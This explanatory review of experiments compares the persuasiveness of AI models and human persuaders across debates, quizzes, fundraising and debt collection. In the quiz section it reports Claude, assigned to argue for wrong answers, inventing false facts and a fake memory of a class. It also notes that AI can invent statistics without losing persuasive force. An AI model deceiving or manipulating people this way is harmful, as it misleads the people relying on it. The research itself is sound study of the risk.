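Two early live contests between an AI and human persuaders recruited online each found an advantage for the AI in at least some conditions. But a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies, found almost no difference on average.

### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people in the United States with either GPT-4 or another participant. A computer assigned each person to argue for or against a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. The two sides had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

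In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was told to use these details to be more convincing. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who did not have this information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval | p-value |
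|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it had personal data. Without it, the estimated effect was still in GPT-4's favour, but the interval ranged from a small disadvantage to a large advantage.

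### What the 81.2% and the 64.4% refer to

Salvi and colleagues modelled the odds that a participant's final rating was above any given point on the scale, adjusting for their first rating. GPT-4 with personal data multiplied those odds by 1.812. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose 20% of people end up on their opponent's side after debating with a person. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.453, and converting back gives a probability of

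0.453 / (1 + 0.453) ≈ 0.31.

The share therefore rises from 20% to 31%, which is 56% more people, not 81% more. The result depends on the starting share:

| Share after debating with a person (invented) | With GPT-4 and personal data (95% interval) | With GPT-4 alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% (24% to 39%) | 23% (17% to 31%) |
| 50% | 64% (56% to 72%) | 55% (46% to 64%) |
| 80% | 88% (83% to 91%) | 83% (77% to 88%) |

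The paper's other well-known figure, 64.4%, is the same result in a different form, since 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644. It is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which a debate with GPT-4 using personal data was more persuasive than a debate with a person. Ties are common on a five-point scale. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 39% of all comparisons and people in 21%.

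Secondary accounts often omit this condition. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, and *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* gives 64.4% without mentioning ties. Neither figure means that GPT-4 changed 64% of people's minds. The 81.7% rise in odds given in some accounts comes from the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which had 820 participants.

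In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimate the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data at 0.36 points on the five-point scale (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60), or 9% of the scale's range. But part of this advantage arose because the human opponents did badly. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards their assigned side, and so away from their opponent's. Defending a position for ten minutes may have strengthened their belief in it. Voters and customers rarely have to do that while someone is trying to persuade them, so the experiment may be a poor measure of how persuasive people are in ordinary conversation.

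### Whether the personal data helped

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (p = 0.04), but this result came from a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

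The correction still includes the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. That claim depends on the difference between two effects of personal information, an estimated 48.7% increase in the odds for GPT-4 and a 15.7% decrease for people. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05 for this difference. The human debaters also had only a few minutes to read the personal information and work out how to use it. In the much larger British experiments described earlier, personal information added just 0.43 points to an AI's persuasive effect.

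### A quiz with persuaders who could win a bonus

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave human persuaders an incentive to persuade well. (Some works cite an earlier version of the paper as Schoenegger and colleagues.) In their first experiment, 888 people in the United States took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful and that their partner could be a person or an AI.

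Some questions had an invented wrong answer, others were true-or-false trivia, and others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. One trivia question was whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle. One human persuader, told to argue for the wrong answer, claimed the ship was the Terrier, named after the builder's favourite dog breed. Claude claimed it was the Endeavour and said it remembered this from a history of science class.

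| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the persuader, when it argued for the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Answers that followed the persuader, when it argued for the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers, when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers, when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

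(The first two rows score forecasts against the recent trend shown to the persuader, and the last two against what later happened.)

Overall, quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). These rates overstate how much either persuaded them, because most people who followed correct advice would have answered correctly anyway. A better measure is how their accuracy differed from that of the people who worked alone. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, both changes were 7.8 points.

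Claude's advantage was more robust when it was misleading people. Over 90% of people working alone got twelve of the questions right. Without those questions, Claude's lead when arguing for the right answer fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its lead when arguing for the wrong answer stayed at about 10 points.

Because persuaders argued for each answer about equally often, the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out. Quiz takers averaged about 69% correct with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, the same as those who worked alone. The most accurate quiz takers earned a 10-pound bonus on top of the basic 5 pounds, so following bad advice reduced a person's chance of the bonus rather than costing a fixed amount per mistake.

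### Why Claude's lead shrank

Human persuaders did equally well throughout the quiz, but Claude's lead over them started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, a trend that would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, the rate of following Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with human persuaders made almost no difference.

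Quiz takers may therefore have learned to distrust Claude. This comparison isn't randomised, and people who resist once may be harder to persuade in general, but that would also be true with human persuaders. Most quiz takers recognised Claude as an AI, but that belief alone probably doesn't explain the decline, because among people with human persuaders, even those who thought they were talking to an AI didn't become significantly less persuadable.

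Claude's style may have helped it at first and then made its mistakes more damaging. It averaged 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. Its use of such words statistically accounted for part of its advantage. The effect of length was not significant once the analysis included several features of style. But nobody varied Claude's wording at random, so something else about its messages could explain that advantage.

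Liu and colleagues tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, on 374 people. This experiment had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the types of question that appeared in both. People followed DeepSeek slightly more often than the humans, but the difference was significant only when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (34.7% against 28.2%). The two groups took part at different times and people were not randomly assigned between them, so this is weaker evidence than the result for Claude.

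### How the meta-analysis chose its studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 for papers on AI with a word such as "persuasion" in the title. They found 199 records, or 112 after removing duplicates, and read 49 papers in full. They excluded 38 for methodological reasons, such as lacking a valid human comparison, and four for missing statistics. The remaining seven together had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates.

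| Topic | Model | Format | Estimates | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | 1 | 708 |
| Politics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | 2 | 8,411 |
| Politics | GPT-4 | Conversation | 2 | 600 |
| Health | GPT-4 | Single text | 2 | 734 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Single text | 1 | 4,116 |
| Health | GPT-3 | Single text | 2 | 1,245 |
| Politics | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single text | 2 | 1,608 |

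The strict criteria make it more likely that a difference comes from the persuader rather than from something else, such as the website. But the studies measured different outcomes. Liu's quiz recorded which answers people chose, while the two estimates for health messages by GPT-3 are based on how effective readers thought the messages were.

To combine such results, Hölbling and colleagues converted them to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

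*g* = *J* × (mean for AI − mean for humans) / standard deviation.

The factor *J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. In Liu's quiz, the difference was 7.6 points and the standard deviation was 19.8, which gives a *g* of about 0.38. A positive *g* means the AI was more persuasive.

The pooled estimate was *g* = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, this is a half-point advantage for AI, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3 points. An earlier draft, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and found almost the same average, 0.01.

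This interval describes the average across studies, not what a particular AI would achieve against a particular group of people. About 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average was near zero at least partly because studies in which AI was more persuasive offset studies in which people were.

### What the combined model can support

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of language model, the format and the topic explained why results varied between studies. None of these had a significant effect on its own, but a statistical model that included all three explained 82% of the variation. In this combined model, AI had a bigger advantage in conversations than in single texts, GPT-4 did better than Claude, and AI did better on health than on politics.

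These findings are much weaker than they appear from the 82%. Each of the seven studies used a different combination of language model, format and topic. The statistical model has six adjustable numbers, including its starting value, so it can match almost any pattern across seven studies. The starting value, 0.442, is the estimate for GPT-4 in conversations about health, a combination none of the studies tested.

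It also fits one of the best-known results poorly. Going from that starting value to Claude in a conversation about quiz questions requires two adjustments:

0.442 − 0.271 (topic) − 0.236 (Claude) = −0.065.

The combined model predicts that Claude would be slightly less persuasive than people in Liu's quiz, where it was clearly more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be overfitted, meaning it matches quirks of these studies that wouldn't recur in others. Its estimates are reasonable hypotheses to test in new experiments, but they don't give a company good reason to choose GPT-4 over Claude.

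### Why single studies and the average disagree

One possible reason is that many of the studies used old models. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. For *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, researchers used GPT-3 in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to write 50 messages in favour of a smoking ban. The average is therefore weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

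Format might also explain the differences between the estimates, because seven of them compare single texts, in which an AI can't answer objections. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that larger models may have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text doesn't reveal. But the meta-analysis can't separate the effect of format from that of the model's age, since every GPT-3 study used single texts and every Claude study used conversations.

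Conversation doesn't help AI outperform people if it makes both more persuasive. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and also found no overall difference between AI and people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI in those experiments influenced behaviour more than people did in one-way communication, but not in two-way communication. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the conversational format explained AI's advantage, although many of the experiments tested AI other than language models, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists.

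The large political study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also hard to reconcile with both explanations. It used a newer language model than Liu's quiz and tested it in conversation, yet the combined model implies almost no difference between the AI and the human alternative (*g* of about −0.02).

Small studies also tended to report different results from large ones (p = 0.018), which can happen when small studies with dull results go unpublished. A second test found no sign of missing studies. The most unusual result among the small studies came from Salvi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 using personal data. The meta-analysis also includes their version without personal data, which got much less attention and had a smaller estimated advantage.

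The remaining explanation is that the human persuaders had a harder task. A writer can revise a 200-word message before anyone reads it, but a live persuader has to answer within minutes. The change from texts to conversations may therefore have made the human persuaders less effective, as well as making the AI more effective.

### Choosing a fair human opponent

The people in the live contests had little reason to prepare or try hard. Salvi and colleagues paid participants a fixed 3.15 dollars, however persuasive they were. Liu and colleagues paid their persuaders 5 pounds and gave the best 50 of 354 a bonus of 10 pounds. The bonus averaged 1.41 pounds per persuader, far less than a salesperson can earn from a commission.

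Salvi's participants also had to argue for positions they might not hold. GPT-4 with personal data still did better when the analysis included only human opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion. The estimated rise in the odds was larger, at 122.8%, but the interval runs from 6.2% to 367.3%, so arguing against their own views could still have hurt the human debaters somewhat.

A later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much the choice of human persuaders matters. They recruited 132 ordinary persuaders in Britain and offered them the same bonus scheme as in the quiz. They also held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited back roughly the best tenth, of whom 87 took part. Everyone tried to change opinions on the same policy issues.

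| Human persuaders | Reward for success | Human attitude shift | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 10 pounds for the best 10% | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 250 to 1,000 pounds for the best four, plus about 8 pounds per conversation | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |

The tournament winners closed about a third of the gap. They had more talent, higher pay and about three hours of practice, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. AI also did better than champion debaters and professional canvassers, so weak opponents probably don't explain its whole advantage. But testing only the ordinary group would have overstated AI's lead over skilled people by several points.

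Researchers also have to decide how much to limit the AI. To test whether it chooses better arguments, they should give both sides the same time and message length. A study of what happens when a charity replaces its staff with AI should instead let the AI write as fast and as much as it would in use, because speed is part of what the charity is buying.

The right human opponent also depends on the decision. The charity should compare the AI with its own canvassers, given their usual training and pay. An online forum worried about covert chatbots should compare the chatbots with its regular members, who choose their own subjects and may have argued about them for years.

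## AI against debaters and professional canvassers

The tournament winners in the last section were better persuaders than ordinary people, but they had no professional training. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. AI changed opinions more than any group of people did, and it raised more money for a charity than the fundraisers did. It lost its lead over the debaters only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

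### The persuaders and their rewards

The first experiment included the ordinary people, the tournament winners and 56 elite debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had competed for nearly nine years on average. After coaching, 43 of them returned for the second experiment. The third and fourth experiments used canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

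| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Notice | Paid research | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 | None | None | None |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days | None | About 13 |
| 19 canvassers | £140 | 7 days | None | None |
| 56 debaters | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours | About 5 |
| 43 coached debaters | £30 | About 6 weeks in all | 16 hours in all | About 25 in all |

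The debaters and canvassers competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. The debaters also earned the same kind of per-conversation bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. They averaged about £8.50 per conversation at first and £10 after coaching.

The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. These included keeping the monarchy and raising the state pension age. The AI and the other people argued for the same positions, so a position that was easy to argue would have helped them as well as the debaters.

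### How the conversations worked

Persuadees rated their agreement with one of the positions and were then randomly assigned to an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AIs included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British policy experiments.

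Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human or AI, so the experiments measure the effect of an unlabelled AI, which an unknown share of persuadees recognised as AI.

To estimate each group's effect, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

rating afterwards = *b* × rating before + issue + type of persuader + earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual persuadee + chance.

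The statistical model includes terms for individuals because the conversations weren't independent. The 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations in total, and most persuadees took part in more than one.

### The size of AI's lead

| Human persuaders | Their attitude shift | AI's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |
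| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 points, and even the debaters had only about two-thirds of that effect. The canvassers had held thousands of conversations but did no better than the tournament winners. Their experience was in fundraising, which may require different skills from typing arguments about pensions.

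AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The lead was smaller among people who already tended to agree, perhaps because their support had less room to increase.

People who left early could have distorted these results. About 5% of matched persuadees in the first experiment and 4% in the second never gave a final rating, and dropout was lower among those who talked with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, which remove the surplus people from the group with fewer dropouts in the ways that would change the result most. AI still led after the adjustment least favourable to it.

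An average can also hide a few exceptional people. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of individuals in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates, which count returning debaters twice, was higher than the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 4 points below the AI. But a typical debater held fewer than 20 conversations in the first experiment, too few for a precise individual estimate. The analysis therefore moved each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect.

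Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 estimates would have passed the same test by chance. Some people may still be able to beat an AI regularly, but these data contain no evidence of it.

### A debate in which both sides can reply

In these experiments, the debaters never argued against the AI. Each person being persuaded heard only one side, so nobody else was there to point out weak arguments. This setup is realistic for a fundraising message, but less so for an election or a courtroom.

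*This House Debates AI* tested the language model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2% of the judgements and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

This is a much weaker result for AI, but the model was older than most of those in Hackenburg's experiments. The raters also judged the quality of a debate instead of reporting their own change of opinion, and a debater can win on quality without changing anyone's mind. Researchers could test whether a human opponent reduces an AI's influence by comparing the opinions of people who hear the AI alone with those of people who also hear a debater answer it.

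### Coaching the debaters

People often improve after playing against a superior program, as they have in board games. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the 43 returning debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see, for the first time, how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. At any point in an old conversation, the tool could show what the AI would have written in their place.

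The debaters' messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger (2.5 to 5.7).

Coaching may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all. Even an improvement of 2.5 points would have closed only about half of the original gap. The experiment also can't distinguish the effect of coaching from that of practice, because every debater who returned had used the tool. Eight hours is also a short time to change habits formed over nine years of competition.

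### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also included an AI that had to match the debaters' usual message length and writing speed. These limits reduced the attitude shift it produced by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), and the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that AI's advantage did not come mainly from better judgement about which argument to use, because then it should have kept most of its lead.

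The table shows how much the limits changed. The total word count is a rough estimate from the average length and number of replies, and the debaters' claim count is calculated from their reported increase.

| | Words per reply | Replies | Words in total | Fact-checkable claims | Lead over coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 | 4.1 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 | 0.0 points |
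| Coached debaters | 61 | 4.7 | 290 | 5 | – |

People stayed about as long with the limited AI as with the unlimited one, so the loss didn't come from shorter conversations. They rated the limited AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a scale of 0 to 100, and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were only 6 or 7 points lower. The limits seem to have reduced the information people received more than the rapport they felt.

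However, the limits changed length and speed together. Persuadees may have been affected by getting fewer arguments, or they may have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for each short reply. Testing all four combinations of long or short and fast or slow replies would show which mattered.

The website may also have exaggerated the human disadvantage. It disabled copying and pasting, to stop human persuaders from using AI text, and prevented them from typing while they waited for an answer. The debaters had spent hours on research but had to type everything from scratch, whereas campaign staff can paste in a prepared paragraph within seconds. Since AI's lead disappeared when it had to write like the debaters, letting the debaters write a little more like the AI might also have reduced the lead.

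### Whether the claims explain the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better because it delivers more information. They compared the average number of claims with the average attitude shift in 13 conditions, such as conversations with the debaters or with a particular AI model. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in those average shifts. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 has the same predicted effect as going from 10 to 20.

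This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94. With 13 data points, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.98, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The conditions with many claims also had longer messages and faster replies, and any of these could have produced the pattern. The correlation is also between averages, so it doesn't show that adding a claim to a particular conversation would make it more persuasive.

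The researchers also analysed individual conversations. After they accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.9 points and no longer significant. This fits their explanation, but the person being persuaded also affects the number of claims. An interested person asks more questions, which draws out more claims, and may also be easier to persuade.

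The AI with limits is a problem for the idea that claims explain everything. It made 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 5, yet they were equally persuasive. Suppose that the fall from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole loss of 4.2 points. Each doubling in the number of claims would then be worth

4.2 / log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 points,

and the limited AI should have beaten the debaters by more than 3 points. The interval for that comparison ends at 1.6. The debaters may therefore have chosen better claims or explained them better, or some of the AI's loss may have come from the delay. A cleaner test would have the same AI write equally long messages at the same speed, with either many claims or few.

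Persuadees barely noticed inaccuracy, and the count of claims includes both true and false ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If listeners hardly react to errors, an AI can invent a statistic and remain almost as persuasive during the conversation, and the listener may leave feeling well informed. A persuader's success is therefore weak evidence that the argument was accurate, and listeners' own judgement gives them little protection against false claims. Someone else, such as an opponent, a journalist or the company that runs the AI, would have to check the claims.

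### Raising money for Save the Children

An AI that changes opinions may not be good at changing behaviour. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations.

Eighteen canvassers took part. They came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Potential donors talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that had persuaded people to take real actions in the earlier research.

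People who talked with Claude donated an average of 14.7 pence more of their pound than those who talked with a canvasser. An earlier version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8 pence. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, so the canvassers raised them by less than about 7.4 pence.

Persuadees also rated Claude higher on every persuasive technique in the questionnaire, such as stirring emotions or helping them plan how to act, although Claude had been told to use only one of them. These ratings are weak evidence about how Claude succeeded, because people who like a conversation partner tend to rate everything about that partner more highly, and people who have just given money may look for reasons to justify it.

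The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, but the format probably didn't, because they had to type and couldn't use their voice or facial expressions. The money was also a small bonus that persuadees had only just received, whereas the firm's donors had given an average of about £36 each. Someone willing to give away 40 pence of a bonus may refuse to hand over bank details. The result shows that an AI can raise more than professionals in a short text chat, but not that a charity would earn more by replacing its street fundraisers.

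### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all persuadees to a follow-up survey. People from the first two experiments answered a median of ten months after their conversation, and those from the third after five months.

| | Attitude shift after the conversation | Attitude shift at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 15% |
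| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

AI's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI kept a larger share of its effect, but both remaining effects were so small that a slight error in the human figure would greatly change that comparison. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

In the earlier British experiments, between 36% and 42% of an AI's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months. The fading seems to slow over time, although the two projects used different models and issues.

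About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1. Their earlier conversation with Claude or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This matters less for a charity than for a political campaign, because a charity keeps what people donate on the day. A campaign may have to talk to a voter again before the election, and these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

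### Getting people to listen

Published criticism has mostly accepted the results and disputed their importance. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteered for long conversations and may not have held strong views.

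Few voters replied to the AI text messages that some campaigns sent before the 2026 American midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If all those who replied had shifted by 12.9 points, the average shift among the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. That estimate is generous, because many people who reply to a campaign don't stay for a 14-minute conversation.

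Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. This is weak evidence against AI persuasion because advertisements can't answer questions as chatbots can, and polls go wrong for many reasons. A campaign could learn more by choosing at random which voters receive AI messages and then comparing turnout or opinions.

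The attention problem also affects human persuaders, since people can ignore their messages just as easily. It limits a campaign's total effect, but it doesn't show that humans would do better than AI once somebody replies. A low response rate also matters less for AI, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional methods. By that estimate AI is cheaper, but by much less than the price of generating text would suggest, because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

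Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with. A doctor who writes to a patient can draw on trust that neither an AI nor a champion debater has in a first conversation. Speech could also change the comparison, because people talk much faster than they type, and an AI speaking at a normal pace can't deliver 300 words in a second.

None of the persuaders were salespeople or negotiators. The debaters and canvassers asked people to agree with a policy or give part of a £1 bonus, and they couldn't lower a price or change a contract. A salesperson has to persuade someone who will pay, and can lose the sale by talking too much. The large amount of information that wins an argument about pensions could tire a customer or give a supplier more statements to challenge.

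## Field experiments: sales, debt collection, hiring and online debate

Most participants in the experiments so far had agreed to take part and had little to lose. Field experiments study people who are repaying a loan, looking for a job or arguing online for their own reasons. The largest found that human callers were considerably better than an AI at collecting overdue loans, but that AI was almost certainly not a language model, because companies began replacing callers with software years before ChatGPT.

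### Calling people who are late with a loan

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese company that lends to online shoppers. When a borrower misses a monthly payment, the company starts phoning on the second day. The caller explains the debt, warns of consequences such as a damaged credit record, and tries to get a promise to pay.

Each month, the company randomly selected 10% of the borrowers who were late for the second time and still had more than 300 yuan (about 42 dollars) of principal to repay. Human callers handled half of these cases throughout. In the other half, an AI called from day 2 to day 5, and people took over on day 6. The experiment covered 147,424 cases, averaging about 1,520 yuan overdue, and followed repayments for a year.

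Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount the company recovered, counting later payments as worth slightly less. If a borrower repays *R*ₜ on day *t* and owed *D* on day 2, the recovered share is

Σ *R*ₜ / (1 + 0.24/365)^(*t* − 2) / *D*.

The 0.24 is the company's usual yearly interest rate, which it could have earned by lending the money to someone else.

| Days past due | AI first, people from day 6 | People throughout | Gap |
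|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 points |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 points |

The gap grew while the AI was calling and mostly closed within days of people taking over. The remaining 0.7 points are worth about 10 yuan on an average debt.

A second comparison shows what happens when human callers don't take over. The company permanently left nearly all debts with 300 yuan or less of remaining principal to the AI, which allows a regression discontinuity design comparing debts just above and below that limit. Borrowers with 299 yuan left to repay should be much like those with 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the limit probably comes from the change of caller. Repayment was 9.2 points lower with the AI after 30 days and still 4.6 points lower after a year. Some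 debts just above the limit also started with the AI, so the gap in the first few days understates the human advantage. The result applies only to small debts near the limit.

### Why people collected more

On day 2, human callers phoned each borrower an average of 6.1 times, compared with 4.8 for the AI. Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer wait between the AI's calls explains only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on that day.

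The human callers also pressured borrowers through other people. By day 4, they were phoning borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, much more often than the AI was. In April 2022, the company stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's deficit through day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. Other things may have changed at the same time, but some of the human advantage probably came from embarrassing borrowers in front of people they knew.

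The conversations themselves also differed. The first call that a borrower answered lasted an average of 28 seconds with the AI and 47 with a person. The AI got a promise to pay in 44.2% of these calls, and people got one in 65.0%. Borrowers were also less likely to pay after promising the AI:

| Caller | Paid the same day after promising | Paid the same day without promising |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 34.4% | 21.7% |
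| Person | 53.9% | 27.9% |

The AI recorded only promises to pay that day, and about 66% of the borrowers who made one broke it. Human callers also accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day. Of the borrowers who made promises to them, 46% hadn't yet paid, but some still had time. The rate of broken promises was therefore at least 20 points higher for the AI.

Some of the AI's recorded promises were mistakes. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found one in only 84. If the other 16 borrowers were as likely to pay as those who made no promise, the share of real promisers who paid the AI the same day was

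(34.4 − 0.16 × 21.7) / 0.84 ≈ 36.8%.

That is still far below the 53.9% for human callers. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding and is less unpleasant to break. But promises were not assigned at random, so human callers may have been better at persuading borrowers who could pay, who then both promised and paid.

### What the scripted caller says about language models

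Choi and colleagues' description of the AI callers doesn't fit a language model, though they don't name the technology. The callers, which the company introduced in 2018, sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories, replied from prepared scripts, and spoke in an easily recognisable synthetic voice. If a borrower yelled or complained in a way that fitted no category, the AI ended the call. The last version in the study entered testing in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

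A language model might do better because it could respond to an unusual excuse or work out a repayment plan, but better software doesn't necessarily raise the total collected. The largest improvement from upgrading the AI added 3.0 points to what the company had recovered by day 5. Human callers then collected less on day 6, and the total was no longer significantly higher. The better AI seems to have collected mostly money that they would have collected soon afterwards.

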